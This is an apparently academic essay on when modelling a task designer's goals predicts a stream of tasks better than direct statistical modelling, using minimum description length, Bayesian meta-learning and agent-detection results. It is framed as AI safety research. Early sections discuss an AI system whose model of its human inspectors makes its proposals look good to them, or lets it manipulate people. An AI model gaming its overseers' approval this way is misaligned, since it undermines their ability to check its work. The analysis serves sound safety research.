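# When inferring a task designer's goals predicts a stream of tasks better than modelling the tasks directly

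## The question, and how prediction is measured in bits

A learning system that receives a stream of tasks can often predict something about the next one. It can look for regularities in the tasks themselves, or it can infer what the task designer is trying to achieve and work out what such a person would set next. Which method predicts better is a question for statistics and information theory. It also matters to AI safety, because a system that uses the second method contains a model of someone's goals, even if nobody intended it to.

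Suppose a tutor sets arithmetic exercises for one pupil. The first dozen are additions of two-digit numbers. The pupil gets most of them right but goes wrong whenever a column adds up to ten or more, so that a one must be carried to the next column. The tutor then sets three carrying exercises in a row. A predictor that works from the exercises alone keeps counts (how often each kind has come up, which kind tends to follow which, whether the numbers are growing), and after three carrying exercises it predicts a fourth. A predictor that models the tutor's purpose works from the hypothesis that the tutor wants the pupil to master carrying, and it also predicts carrying for exercise sixteen. Their predictions differ once the pupil gets five carrying sums right in a row, because the counts still favour carrying but a tutor with that aim would now move on.

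The first predictor could also record the pupil's marks. After enough tutors, it would learn that a run of correct answers tends to come before a change of topic. It would then make the same forecast as the second predictor without modelling what tutors want. The two would still differ in how much they had to learn to make that forecast, and this difference can be measured.

The *task stream* is the sequence of tasks a learner receives, along with any accompanying information, such as wording, rewards or scores. The process that produces it is the *task generator*, and a generator that chooses tasks to achieve a goal is a *designer*. A *direct model* predicts tasks from observable features and past tasks, with no variable for anyone's goal. A *goal model* predicts them from a hidden goal and a *planner*, which maps a goal and a situation to the tasks a designer would set. The question is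 when a goal model gives a shorter total description of a task stream than a direct model does, counting the bits needed to describe both the model and the tasks.

### Why the question arose in AI safety

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, who were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged AI safety researchers to put more work into AI systems that do without "human models", meaning learned models of what people approve of or of other aspects of how people think. Their main worry was that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a new city's transit network, and people inspect its proposals before building anything. If the system has learned a great deal about transit and nothing about its inspectors, a proposal that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good proposal. If the system also has an accurate model of what inspectors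 like, the proposal may look good partly because of that model, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. They also worried that a system with bugs would be better able to manipulate people if it had a good model of their psychology.

After making this case, Kumar and Garrabrant listed reasons why human models are hard to avoid, one of which raises the present question. Even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people, they wrote, "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A transit network clearly does, because it is built for human passengers. They argued that abstract puzzles also carry information about the people who made them, especially when the makers have tuned the puzzles to stand in for problems that people care about. They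 thought an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. That seems right, though a person still has to write the procedure, which could therefore carry some information about its writer.

"A little" leaves open how much information leaks and whether a learner has any reason to pick it up. To go further, we need a unit of measurement.

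### Code length

Prediction is measured in bits because predicting data is equivalent to compressing it. The *code length* of some data is the number of bits needed to describe them under a model, and an outcome with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats this equivalence as the central fact of the subject. Every probability distribution has a code with these lengths, up to rounding to whole bits, and every code that a receiver can decode without separators between codewords corresponds to a distribution. Likely outcomes get short descriptions, but since the probabilities cannot add up to more than one, a code that shortens some descriptions must lengthen others.

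Say the tutor draws on eight kinds of exercise. A predictor with no information about which comes next gives each a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 3 bits on every exercise. A second predictor gives carrying a probability of 1/2 and splits the rest evenly among the other seven kinds, which get 1/14 each. Its loss is 1 bit on a carrying exercise and log₂ 14, about 3.8 bits, on any other. If the tutor sets carrying half the time, the second predictor's average loss is 2.4 bits, which is 0.6 bits less per exercise than the first predictor's, or 60 bits less over a hundred exercises. If carrying comes up only one time in eight, the second predictor's average loss is nearly 3.5 bits, which is worse than the first predictor's 3 bits.

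The code has to be fixed before the data arrive. As Grünwald points out, anyone can design a code after the event that compresses the observed sequence into a single bit. With a code chosen beforehand, the chance of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The same problem arises with goals, since for any finished list of exercises one can invent a tutor who wanted exactly that list. Measured in bits, the invented purpose explains nothing, however well it seems to fit, because describing it takes as long as writing out the list.

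### Three ways to code a stream

The probabilities in the tutor example were assumed. A real learner has to estimate them from data, and a complete description of the stream includes the bits this takes. Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of model and data. This total can be calculated in more than one way.

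Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present the codes as a protocol in which Alice sends data to Bob. In the *two-part code*, Alice first sends the model, then the data encoded with its help. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis she picked and D is the data. If stating the rule "half of these exercises need carrying" takes 20 bits, and the rule saves 0.6 bits an exercise, she saves bits overall after 34 exercises. The first term is the weak point because, as Grünwald observes, the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another, and the crude form of MDL gives no guidance on which code to use. "The tutor wants the pupil to master carrying" is a short message if Alice and Bob already share a word for mastery and a theory of how tutors behave, but a very long one if they don't.

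In the *Bayesian mixture code* Alice never announces a hypothesis. She and Bob agree in advance on a set of hypotheses with prior weights, and they encode the data with the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign:

P(D) = Σ w(H) · P(D|H)

The average is at least as large as any single weighted term in it, so the code length is at most −log₂ P(D|H) − log₂ w(H) for every H in the set. With sixteen candidate goals of equal weight, not knowing which is right adds at most 4 bits to the total code length, however long the stream is. For the same reason, the mixture's code is never longer than a two-part code that uses the same weights.

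The *prequential code* (short for "predictive sequential") predicts each item from the earlier ones and adds up the bits needed to encode the items under those predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob care only whether an exercise needs carrying, and both estimate the probability of carrying as the number of carrying exercises so far plus one, divided by the number of exercises so far plus two. The tutor sets carrying, carrying, no carrying, carrying. The rule gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, so they take 1, 0.58, 2 and 0.74 bits, or 4.32 bits in all. Bob updates his counts after each exercise just as Alice does, so he ends up with the same fitted model without her sending him any parameters.

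The product of those four probabilities is 1/20, which is exactly the probability the Bayesian mixture gives the sequence if every rate of carrying between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely. So a Bayesian mixture, read one item at a time, is a prequential code. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that counting rules reproduce a mixture exactly for coins and dice, but that in most other models the two can be made to behave only similarly, not identically.

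### The price of a free parameter

Over four exercises, the counting rule used more bits than a fair-coin code, which would have used 4. If the tutor instead sets 100 exercises, 80 of which need carrying, the fair-coin code needs 100 bits. A code that has the right rate of 0.8 from the start needs 72.2 bits. The counting rule needs 75.5, which is 3.3 more, because it has to learn the rate from the exercises.

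For a model with k free parameters and n items the price is roughly

(k/2) · log₂ n bits,

which for k = 1 and n = 100 comes to 3.3. (The agreement here is lucky. In general there is an added constant that doesn't depend on n.) The reason for the half is a matter of precision. With n items one can pin down a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so Alice gains nothing by stating it more finely than that. She needs about √n distinct values, and picking one of √n values takes half of log₂ n bits. Grünwald contrasts this with a cruder code that spends log₂(n+1) bits on each parameter and so pays about double for precision of no use.

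Ten parameters add 33 bits to the code length for a stream of 100 tasks and 66 bits for a stream of 10,000. The total grows, but the addition per task falls from a third of a bit to less than a hundredth, so even a model with many parameters can become worth using on a long enough stream. Grünwald and Roos show that the formula holds, up to the constant, for all three codes, though only on average for the prequential code. The formula requires a well-behaved family of models, such as coins, bell curves or Poisson counts, and best-fitting parameters that stay clear of the edges of their range. Grünwald also warns that k must be much smaller than n.

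A neural network breaks that last condition badly, since it may have far more weights than training examples. Most of those weights do not act as independent free parameters, so counting (k/2) log₂ n bits for them would give an absurdly large total. For networks, one can instead take the total prequential code length and subtract the code length of the same data under the final trained model. The excess is the number of extra bits needed because the model was still learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) both estimate it as the area between the training loss curve and the curve's final level, although the second calls this estimate crude. Yang and colleagues proved that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the excess is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. On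 two standard sets of labelled images, the excess also tracked the gap between training and test error, with correlations above 0.9.

### Why training on log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

A *meta-learner* is a system trained across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. A neural network trained this way isn't given a weighted set of hypotheses about tutors, so it has to learn something like one from experience. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes what such a network learns. Applied to the tutor example, each round of training begins with the trainer drawing a tutor at random from some population and resetting the network's memory. The exercises then arrive one at a time, and before each one the network assigns probabilities to what will come. Its *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the exercise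 that came, which in base 2 is the code length of that exercise in bits. The trainer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, then draws another tutor.

The network never finds out which tutor it has, so its average loss over many rounds depends only on how well its probabilities match the frequency of each sequence of exercises across the whole population of tutors. Those frequencies are a Bayesian mixture, with each kind of tutor weighted by how common it is. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that any predictor's expected loss exceeds the mixture's by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. The mixture therefore has the lowest possible expected loss. It predicts the next exercise by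 weighting each kind of tutor by how well that kind accounts for the exercises so far. A trained network can do this with its weights frozen, because the updating happens in its memory.

Ortega and colleagues tested this account on tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should leave it in the same state. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. They trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed nearly the same lattice of counts that the theory predicts.

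The result holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the mixture, training reaches the minimum, and the new tutor comes from the population that supplied the old ones. Genewein and colleagues caution that frontier models may violate any of these conditions, and that developers train them on a mixture of sources that nobody has written down. They still expect models to move closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

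Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) link prediction to description length in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, first circulated in 2024. A sequence model's next-token losses, summed over a sequence, equal the sequence's prequential code length term for term. Early mistakes count as much as late ones, so training rewards fast adaptation as well as eventual accuracy. To test the effect of this objective, they trained two versions of the same transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. One version predicted the next, unseen data point, and the other predicted a point already in its context. The version trained on unseen points generalised better from short contexts, especially on the harder problems, but the two performed equally well with long contexts.

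The training loss leaves out the bits needed to describe the learner itself. Elmoznino and colleagues state that a full description of the data must include them, and that a learner trained on a single dataset could achieve a low loss by memorising it. They rely on training across many datasets to prevent this. The omission can favour goal models, because a network that can already reason about purposes can apply that ability to a new task stream without the loss on that stream including the bits needed to describe it. Low training loss also doesn't guarantee low loss on an unfamiliar kind of task. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did worse at Mastermind than a baseline that only tracked how often each answer had come up.

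Later work has mostly confirmed the Bayesian account in settings where researchers can compute the ideal predictor. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on a mixture of task families nearly matched the Bayesian forecast after three or four examples. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) also treats the learning curve for fine-tuning, where the weights do change, as a prequential code length.

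The most detailed test is in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026). In one experiment, each symbol in a sequence stood for a hidden pair of parts, each part followed its own random pattern, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changed from one sequence to the next. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs still lost 0.124 bits per symbol compared with knowing the source exactly. A predictor that knew the symbols stood for pairs, but not which assignment was used, lost 0.038. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, no better than the predictor that ignored the pairs. Transformers with eight layers and more training lost 0.040, having found the hidden structure without being given labels for it.

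Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers when the learned assumption is false. They trained them on sources with one fixed pairing, then scrambled the symbols at test time. In the harder of two settings, the network's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. A Bayesian predictor with the same mistaken assumption lost 2.30, and in theory more context cannot bring the loss below about 2.24. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayes to break down when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, and they add that equal loss does not establish that a network computes a Bayesian posterior internally. Likewise, a network could make exactly the same forecasts as a Bayesian who reasons about tutors' aims without having any internal variable that represents an aim.

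### The argument in four premises

Together, these results suggest an argument that a learner trained to predict its tasks well will tend to acquire a model of the goals of whoever sets them. If that is right, Kumar and Garrabrant's concession becomes a serious obstacle, since the system could learn to model humans from the choice of tasks alone, even if developers kept human text and human ratings out of the training data. The argument needs all four of the following premises.

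1. **The tasks come from a purposeful designer.** Someone, or some process with aims, chose them in order to achieve something. The tutor did. A program that draws pairs of numbers at random did not, even if a person wrote the program for a reason.

2. **The goal carries information useful for predicting later tasks.** Being told that the tutor wants the pupil to master carrying must improve the forecast of exercises still to come.

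3. **Goal plus planner is a shorter description than the regularities it replaces.** On one side of the ledger stand the bits that specify the goal, the bits that specify how a designer with that goal would act, and the extra bits for every occasion on which the actual designer does something else. On the other side stand the parameters of a direct model, at about half of log₂ n bits each, and whatever errors that model makes.

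4. **Training finds short descriptions.** The theory of meta-learning describes the predictor with the lowest loss. The premise is that an actual network, trained for a finite time on finite data, gets near it, and gets there by way of the compact description instead of a large collection of special-purpose rules that happen to predict about as well.

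## Direct models and goal models of a task stream

The third premise compares two descriptions of the same tasks, so both have to yield probabilities. A direct model is any rule for computing

p(next task | past tasks, observed context).

The context can include wording, marks or the date, and the rule may be a table of counts or a large neural network, as long as it has no variable for a goal. A goal model computes its forecast in two steps:

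p(next task | past, situation) = Σ p(g | past) · p(next task | g, situation),

where the sum runs over the candidate goals g. The first factor is the learner's current belief about the goal, which it updates by Bayes' rule as tasks arrive. The second comes from the planner. The situation is what the designer knows and can do at the time, for example how the pupil has been doing and how many days remain before a test.

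A learner modelling the tutor with eight kinds of exercise might give a probability of 0.8 to the goal "master carrying" and 0.2 to "general practice", under which all eight kinds are equally likely. While the pupil is struggling, the planner gives a tutor with the first goal a 0.9 probability of setting carrying, so the forecast for carrying is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.745. Once the pupil has got five carrying sums right in a row, the planner lowers the 0.9 to 0.1. The forecast then falls to 0.105, even if the goal probabilities stay the same. If the tutor sets carrying again, the probability of "master carrying" drops from 0.8 to 0.76.

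### What each class can express

Once the goals, their probabilities and the planner are fixed, the sum gives one number for each possible next task. A table of those numbers, without the goals, would be a direct model with the same predictions, so every goal model can be matched by some direct model.

The converse also holds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy (a rule for acting) is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some combination of environment and success condition. So for every fixed rule for choosing tasks, there is some goal that a perfect planner would pursue by following exactly that rule. A goal model can also handle random choice by treating it as uncertainty about which fixed rule the designer follows. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin before each of two exercises to choose addition or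 subtraction. There are four possible pairs, and a goal model can reproduce the program exactly with four equally likely imaginary designers, each of whom wants a different pair.

Like the tutor invented to fit a finished list, these designers explain nothing, because naming one of the four takes 2 bits, the same as writing down two coin tosses. The two classes cover the same distributions but may need very different numbers of bits to describe them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to score how well a goal predicts a system's decisions, and warns that any such score needs protection against goals that merely overfit the system's behaviour. It therefore lets the goal refer only to certain variables, such as states of the world, and not to the system's actions. A tutor's goal could then mention what the pupil is able to do, but not "exercise 14 comes after exercise 13".

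### Goals and labels

The formula for a goal model has the same form as an ordinary mixture of clusters. A learner that receives exercises from several tutors may sort them into source 1, source 2 and source 3, and find that source 3 sets fractions 70% of the time. "Source 3" is then a hidden variable that the learner infers from past tasks and uses to predict the next one. If the school drops fractions from its exam, the label doesn't help predict what the person behind source 3 will set now, so the learner has to observe new exercises and estimate a new percentage. If the hidden variable is instead "wants the pupils to pass the school's exam", the planner can forecast exercises for the new syllabus before the first one arrives.

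A variable counts as the designer's goal if it predicts how the tasks change when the designer's circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent, roughly, as something that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. In the paper's smallest example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will go left. The label "right-going mouse" predicts the mouse's choices only until the cheese is moved. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would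 not adapt to a wider pipe.

The mouse can adapt to a change only if it knows about it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards without its awareness. A good goal model of the tutor should predict new exercises once the school announces the new syllabus, but no change if the school has told nobody. So the planner has to use the tutor's information, which may differ from the learner's.

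Thermostats are a harder case. If a heater started cooling the room, its thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, although the makers would have designed the thermostat differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Many task generators are like this. A program that produces arithmetic exercises from a fixed recipe won't react to a new syllabus, though its programmer may rewrite it next year. Until then, you can predict the exercises as well from knowing which program produces them as from knowing the programmer's goal.

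A label can also be very detailed. A learner could keep a separate set of percentages for source 3 under every syllabus it has seen, and these would match the goal model's forecasts for all those syllabuses. The two could differ only in a new situation, so if the designer's circumstances never vary, we can't tell from the stream whether the learner has a goal or a label.

### Intention as compression

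In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described a method of predicting behaviour by attributing goals, which he called the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett recognised that this method would fit anything. We could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. He replied that this explanation adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to suit.

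Ten years later Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, put the point in terms of code length. Suppose a picture of 900 dots shows five black bars on a white ground, with some random noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Another way to send the picture is to describe the pattern and then the exceptions. If one dot in twenty is wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 258 bits, and if one in four is wrong, about 730. If half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so using the pattern doesn't shorten the message. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

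Dennett then imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with an error rate of 5%. Both make money, and Dennett thought there might be no reason to call one right and the other wrong. Minimum description length gives a way to choose between them, which is to compare the total bits needed to describe each pattern and correct its errors. If Jones is wrong about one dot in four, Brown saves around 470 bits on corrections over 900 dots, so Brown's total is shorter as long as his pattern takes fewer than 470 extra bits to describe. A tutor's goal is usually a pattern like Jones's, with exceptions for days when the tutor is tired or has run out of worksheets.

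In Dennett's Game of Life example, describing a system by its goals saves a great deal of computation but no bits. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule, and in principle a large enough pattern of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognises the pattern can predict what comes next by looking for a good chess move, without updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. But the rule is short and exact, so once you have the starting grid, you can work out every later grid without any more bits. The intentional description is better only for a predictor that is short of computing time or can't see all the cells. Real learners usually have both problems, so a comparison that counts only bits can miss part of what a goal model is good for.

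### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They considered a system that receives an observation and returns an action at each step, and described it in two ways. Their *device* mixture is a weighted average over functions that map the history directly to probabilities for the next action. Their *agent* mixture is a weighted average over goals, with a planner that works out the best actions for each goal. The two mixtures start with a probability of 1/2 each, so after some behaviour has come in, the probability that the system is an agent is

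agent likelihood / (device likelihood + agent likelihood).

In the terms used here, the device mixture is a direct model and the agent mixture is a goal model, although both predict moves rather than tasks.

In the experiments, a triangle followed a path chosen by the experimenters around a walled grid that held four balloons. The device mixture predicted each move from the triangle's previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 contexts, and therefore about 280 trillion deterministic devices. The mixture learned the probabilities of the four moves separately in each context, starting from a uniform prior. The agent mixture had four goals, one per balloon. For each goal, a planner found the best moves from every position, and the model assumed that the triangle would choose one of them except in some unknown fraction of moves.

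That unknown fraction adds little to the code length. If the triangle makes T moves and never lapses, the agent mixture needs ln(T + 1) nats to learn the fraction, at most ln 4 (about 1.4) to identify the balloon, and ln 2 wherever two moves are equally good. (A nat is the unit of code length for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) The device mixture needs ln 4 nats for the first move in every new context and less each time the same reaction recurs. The code lengths in nats were as follows, where lower numbers mean better prediction.

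| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changing target midway, goal allowed to switch | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changing target midway, goal fixed | 64.49 | 92.14 |

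In the circling case, a hand calculation gives about 18 nats under the device mixture for four reactions, each repeated about six times. Giving all four moves equal probability at every step would take 34.7 nats, and the agent mixture did worse than that. In the wall-following case, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the moves without assuming that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The agent mixture predicted the triangle's roundabout route better than the device mixture did, even though the triangle wasted 30 steps. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard the blue balloon is to reach.

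A weakness of the method is that its probabilities only compare the two mixtures with each other. On the random path, the gap of 2.47 nats gives the device mixture a probability of 0.92, even though neither mixture had found a pattern and both needed more nats than the 138.6 that blind guessing would have taken.

The last two rows are the most useful for thinking about task designers. The triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues used a prior under which the chance of a change of goal at step t is 1/(t + 1), so switches become less likely over time. The agent mixture beat the device mixture by 34 nats with this prior, but lost by almost 28 with a fixed goal. A goal model can therefore score badly because its candidates don't include the right goal or the right way of changing goals.

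The comparison slightly favoured the planner, which had the whole map, while the device mixture had information about only one cell. Adding the triangle's coordinates to the device's contexts would have helped little on a single direct journey, though, because such a route enters each cell only once and every new context incurs the full loss of ln 4 nats. A bigger concern is that the planner's computation was not penalised. Orseau and colleagues noted that if devices are penalised for computation but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggested doubling the penalty for the goal's description to compensate.

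### From moves to tasks

We can apply the method to a designer by treating each task as the designer's action and the pupil's answers as the observations. Suppose a tutor is preparing a pupil for a test on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Over 24 exercises, the tutor sets whichever kind the pupil is currently worst at, with two lapses. Guessing each exercise with equal probability for the four kinds takes 2 bits per exercise, or 48 bits in all.

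The direct model predicts the next exercise from the kind of the last one and whether the pupil got it right, which gives eight contexts. After a wrong answer, the tutor repeats the same kind. After a right answer, the tutor moves on to another kind, which is different each time the context recurs. If every context comes up three times, Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices gives 4.3 bits for each of the four contexts with a wrong answer and 6.9 bits for each of the others. The total is 44.9 bits, which is hardly better than guessing. The goal model has four candidate goals, one of which is "pass the test", and a planner that picks the pupil's weakest kind. The formula for agents gives 17.9 bits, including 2 bits for choosing the goal and the bits for both lapses.

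Most of that advantage arises because the table recorded the wrong things, not because the goal model represents a purpose. A direct model that kept the pupil's average mark for each kind and used the rule "set the lowest" would need 15.9 bits, slightly fewer than the goal model, because it has no goal to choose. The rule and the goal model make different predictions only when something changes. If the school drops division from the test and tells the tutor, the goal model stops predicting division at once. The rule keeps predicting division whenever the division marks are lowest. At the lapse rate it has learned so far, each of those mistakes takes about 4.7 bits, compared with 0.2 for a correct prediction.

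This supports one of Kenton and colleagues' two criticisms of the compression approach, that it considers only what a system actually does and so may mistake accidental optimality for agency. Their other criticism is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress. A long stream of tasks mostly avoids this second problem, since even four kinds of exercise can form an enormous number of sequences. The first problem remains unless the designer's circumstances vary during the stream.

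Three cases that Orseau and colleagues took from Dennett illustrate the range. One is a falling stone. Newton's laws predict its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A similar task generator is a worksheet program that adds one to the numbers on every page. "Add one" is a shorter and more exact description of the program than saying that it wants the pupil to face larger numbers.

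For a thermostat, the rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Similarly, adaptive quizzes often give a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Such a quiz could equally be described by the goal of keeping the pupil at the edge of their ability, and comparing the lengths of the two descriptions in bits would not decide between them.

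For the game-player, Orseau and colleagues used the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is purely reactive, because it picks moves without any search. Even so, a mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. An experienced teacher may be similar, making choices that don't fit in a small table but clearly serve an exam result. The goal description's advantage is smaller than it looks, however, because the predictor also needs a planner that can play Go to turn "it wants to win" into an actual move, and that planner has its own description length. The network would also fail the adaptation test if the rules changed, because its weights are fixed, although its developers could retrain it.

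### Does the answer depend on the observer?

All these verdicts depend on prior choices about which devices and goals to include and how much weight to give each. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. To say whether a system is an agent, one must first decide where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They regard these choices as arbitrary and call them a reference frame. If trivial goals counted, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. For a task stream, the boundary might enclose the tutor alone, or the tutor together with the textbook and the examiners, and each choice gives a different designer. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that agents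 can in principle be distinguished from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy by how much more likely it is under one way of generating policies than under another. For example, one can compare near-optimal policies for random rewards with policies drawn completely at random, or use rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The same policy can therefore look more or less goal-directed depending on which two ways of generating policies are compared.

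The question here is which description of the tasks is shorter for a given learner, so the answer depends on the learner. This objection would be serious if the question were whether the tutor really is an agent. A network's architecture and training history make some descriptions short and others long, and once those are fixed, its loss on a stream is a matter of fact. Dennett argued similarly that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then predicts is an objective matter.

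Code length also rules out some trivial goals. Abel and colleagues recall a classic result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Every action is equally good under that reward, so a planner given that goal spreads its probability evenly and compresses nothing. The same is true if a tutor's only goal is good weather, because the tasks it sets don't affect the weather.

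If Orseau and colleagues had started out believing devices to be a thousand times more likely than agents, this would have added 6.9 nats against the agent mixture, just enough to reverse the result for the straight path to the magenta balloon, where the gap was 6.85 nats. Reversing the result for the triangle that changed targets would have required prior odds of about 700 trillion to one in favour of devices. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the prior covers all computable devices, one of those devices consists of an interpreter plus the agent's description, so the direct description is longer than the agent's by at most the length of that interpreter.

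A remaining difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises this question and argues that goal-directedness measures only the fit between a formal model and a system. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tutor might want the pupil to master carrying, or to master it by Friday, and until Friday is near, both goals may imply the same exercises. The learner then has no evidence from the stream to favour either goal, so its choice depends on its prior, which usually favours the goal that is shorter to state. Choosing the wrong goal does not harm prediction as long as both goals imply the same future tasks.

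## When a designer's goal is a sufficient statistic for the next tasks

If you knew what the tutor wanted and how the pupil was doing, the list of earlier exercises might be no further help in predicting the next one. When that is so, the goal can replace the past. As a formula, the condition is

p(next task | goal, situation, past tasks) = p(next task | goal, situation).

In words, future tasks are independent of past tasks given the goal and the observed situation.

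The condition fails for a tutor who works through a textbook, because the next exercise depends on the page they have reached. It also fails for a tutor who never sets the same kind of exercise three times in a row. Adding the page number to the situation for the first tutor, or the last two exercises for the second, makes the condition hold again. But if the situation includes the whole past, the condition holds for every task generator, purposeful or not, and the goal may add nothing.

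### The posterior over goals

A statistic is something one can compute from data, and the learner can't compute the goal, which is hidden. What it can compute is its posterior over goals, b(g) = p(g | past), where the past includes the present situation. The laws of probability give

p(next task | past) = Σ b(g) · p(next task | g, situation, past),

and the condition above lets us drop the past from the last factor, which leaves the formula for a goal model. The past now affects the forecast only through b and the situation, so any two pasts that agree on both give the same forecast. Updating b doesn't require the earlier exercises either. When a new task arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each b(g) by p(task | g, situation) and rescales the results to add up to one. With sixteen candidate goals, the learner therefore needs to keep only fifteen numbers and the situation, whether the tutor has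 set ten exercises or ten thousand.

For this to work over the whole stream, the next situation must depend only on the present one and the task, not on the goal. The pupil's answers usually meet this requirement, because the pupil doesn't know the tutor's goal either. If the tutor has told the pupil privately what the lessons are for, the pupil's effort may be evidence about the goal, and the update then needs an extra factor.

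In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) derived a similar result for systems that learn from rewards. Their agent faces a task drawn at random and then held fixed, such as finding a target whose location it doesn't know. Its best action depends only on the state it can see and its posterior over tasks. The agent's own past actions are not evidence about the task, because it chose them without being told what the task was. The exact posterior is intractable except in the simplest cases, so they trained a separate part of the network to approximate it, using information about the true task as the training signal. They also point out that an agent often doesn't need the full posterior to act optimally.

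### Causal states and the smallest summary

The same is true of prediction. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the physics of complex systems, describes exactly how much a predictor can forget. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines a *causal state* as the set of all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. A program that tosses a fair coin to choose between addition and subtraction has one causal state, because no past changes the forecast. A program that strictly alternates the two has two causal states, and a predictor needs 1 bit of memory to know which state the program is in.

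Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are the smallest sufficient statistic. No summary can predict better than the whole past, because anyone with the whole past could compute the summary. Causal states predict as well as the whole past because, by definition, they merge only pasts with identical forecasts. A summary that predicts equally well may split a causal state, but it can't merge pasts from different causal states, because that would replace two distinct forecasts with their average, which is more uncertain than the two are on average. Causal states therefore need the least memory, and any equally good summary that needs no more memory is the same one with different labels, apart from pasts that have probability zero.

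The proofs assume that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time, and that the predictor has no outside information. A course that starts with easy exercises and ends with a test is not stationary. The definition still makes sense for such a course, and marks and wording can count as part of the stream, but the theorems don't apply to it as they stand.

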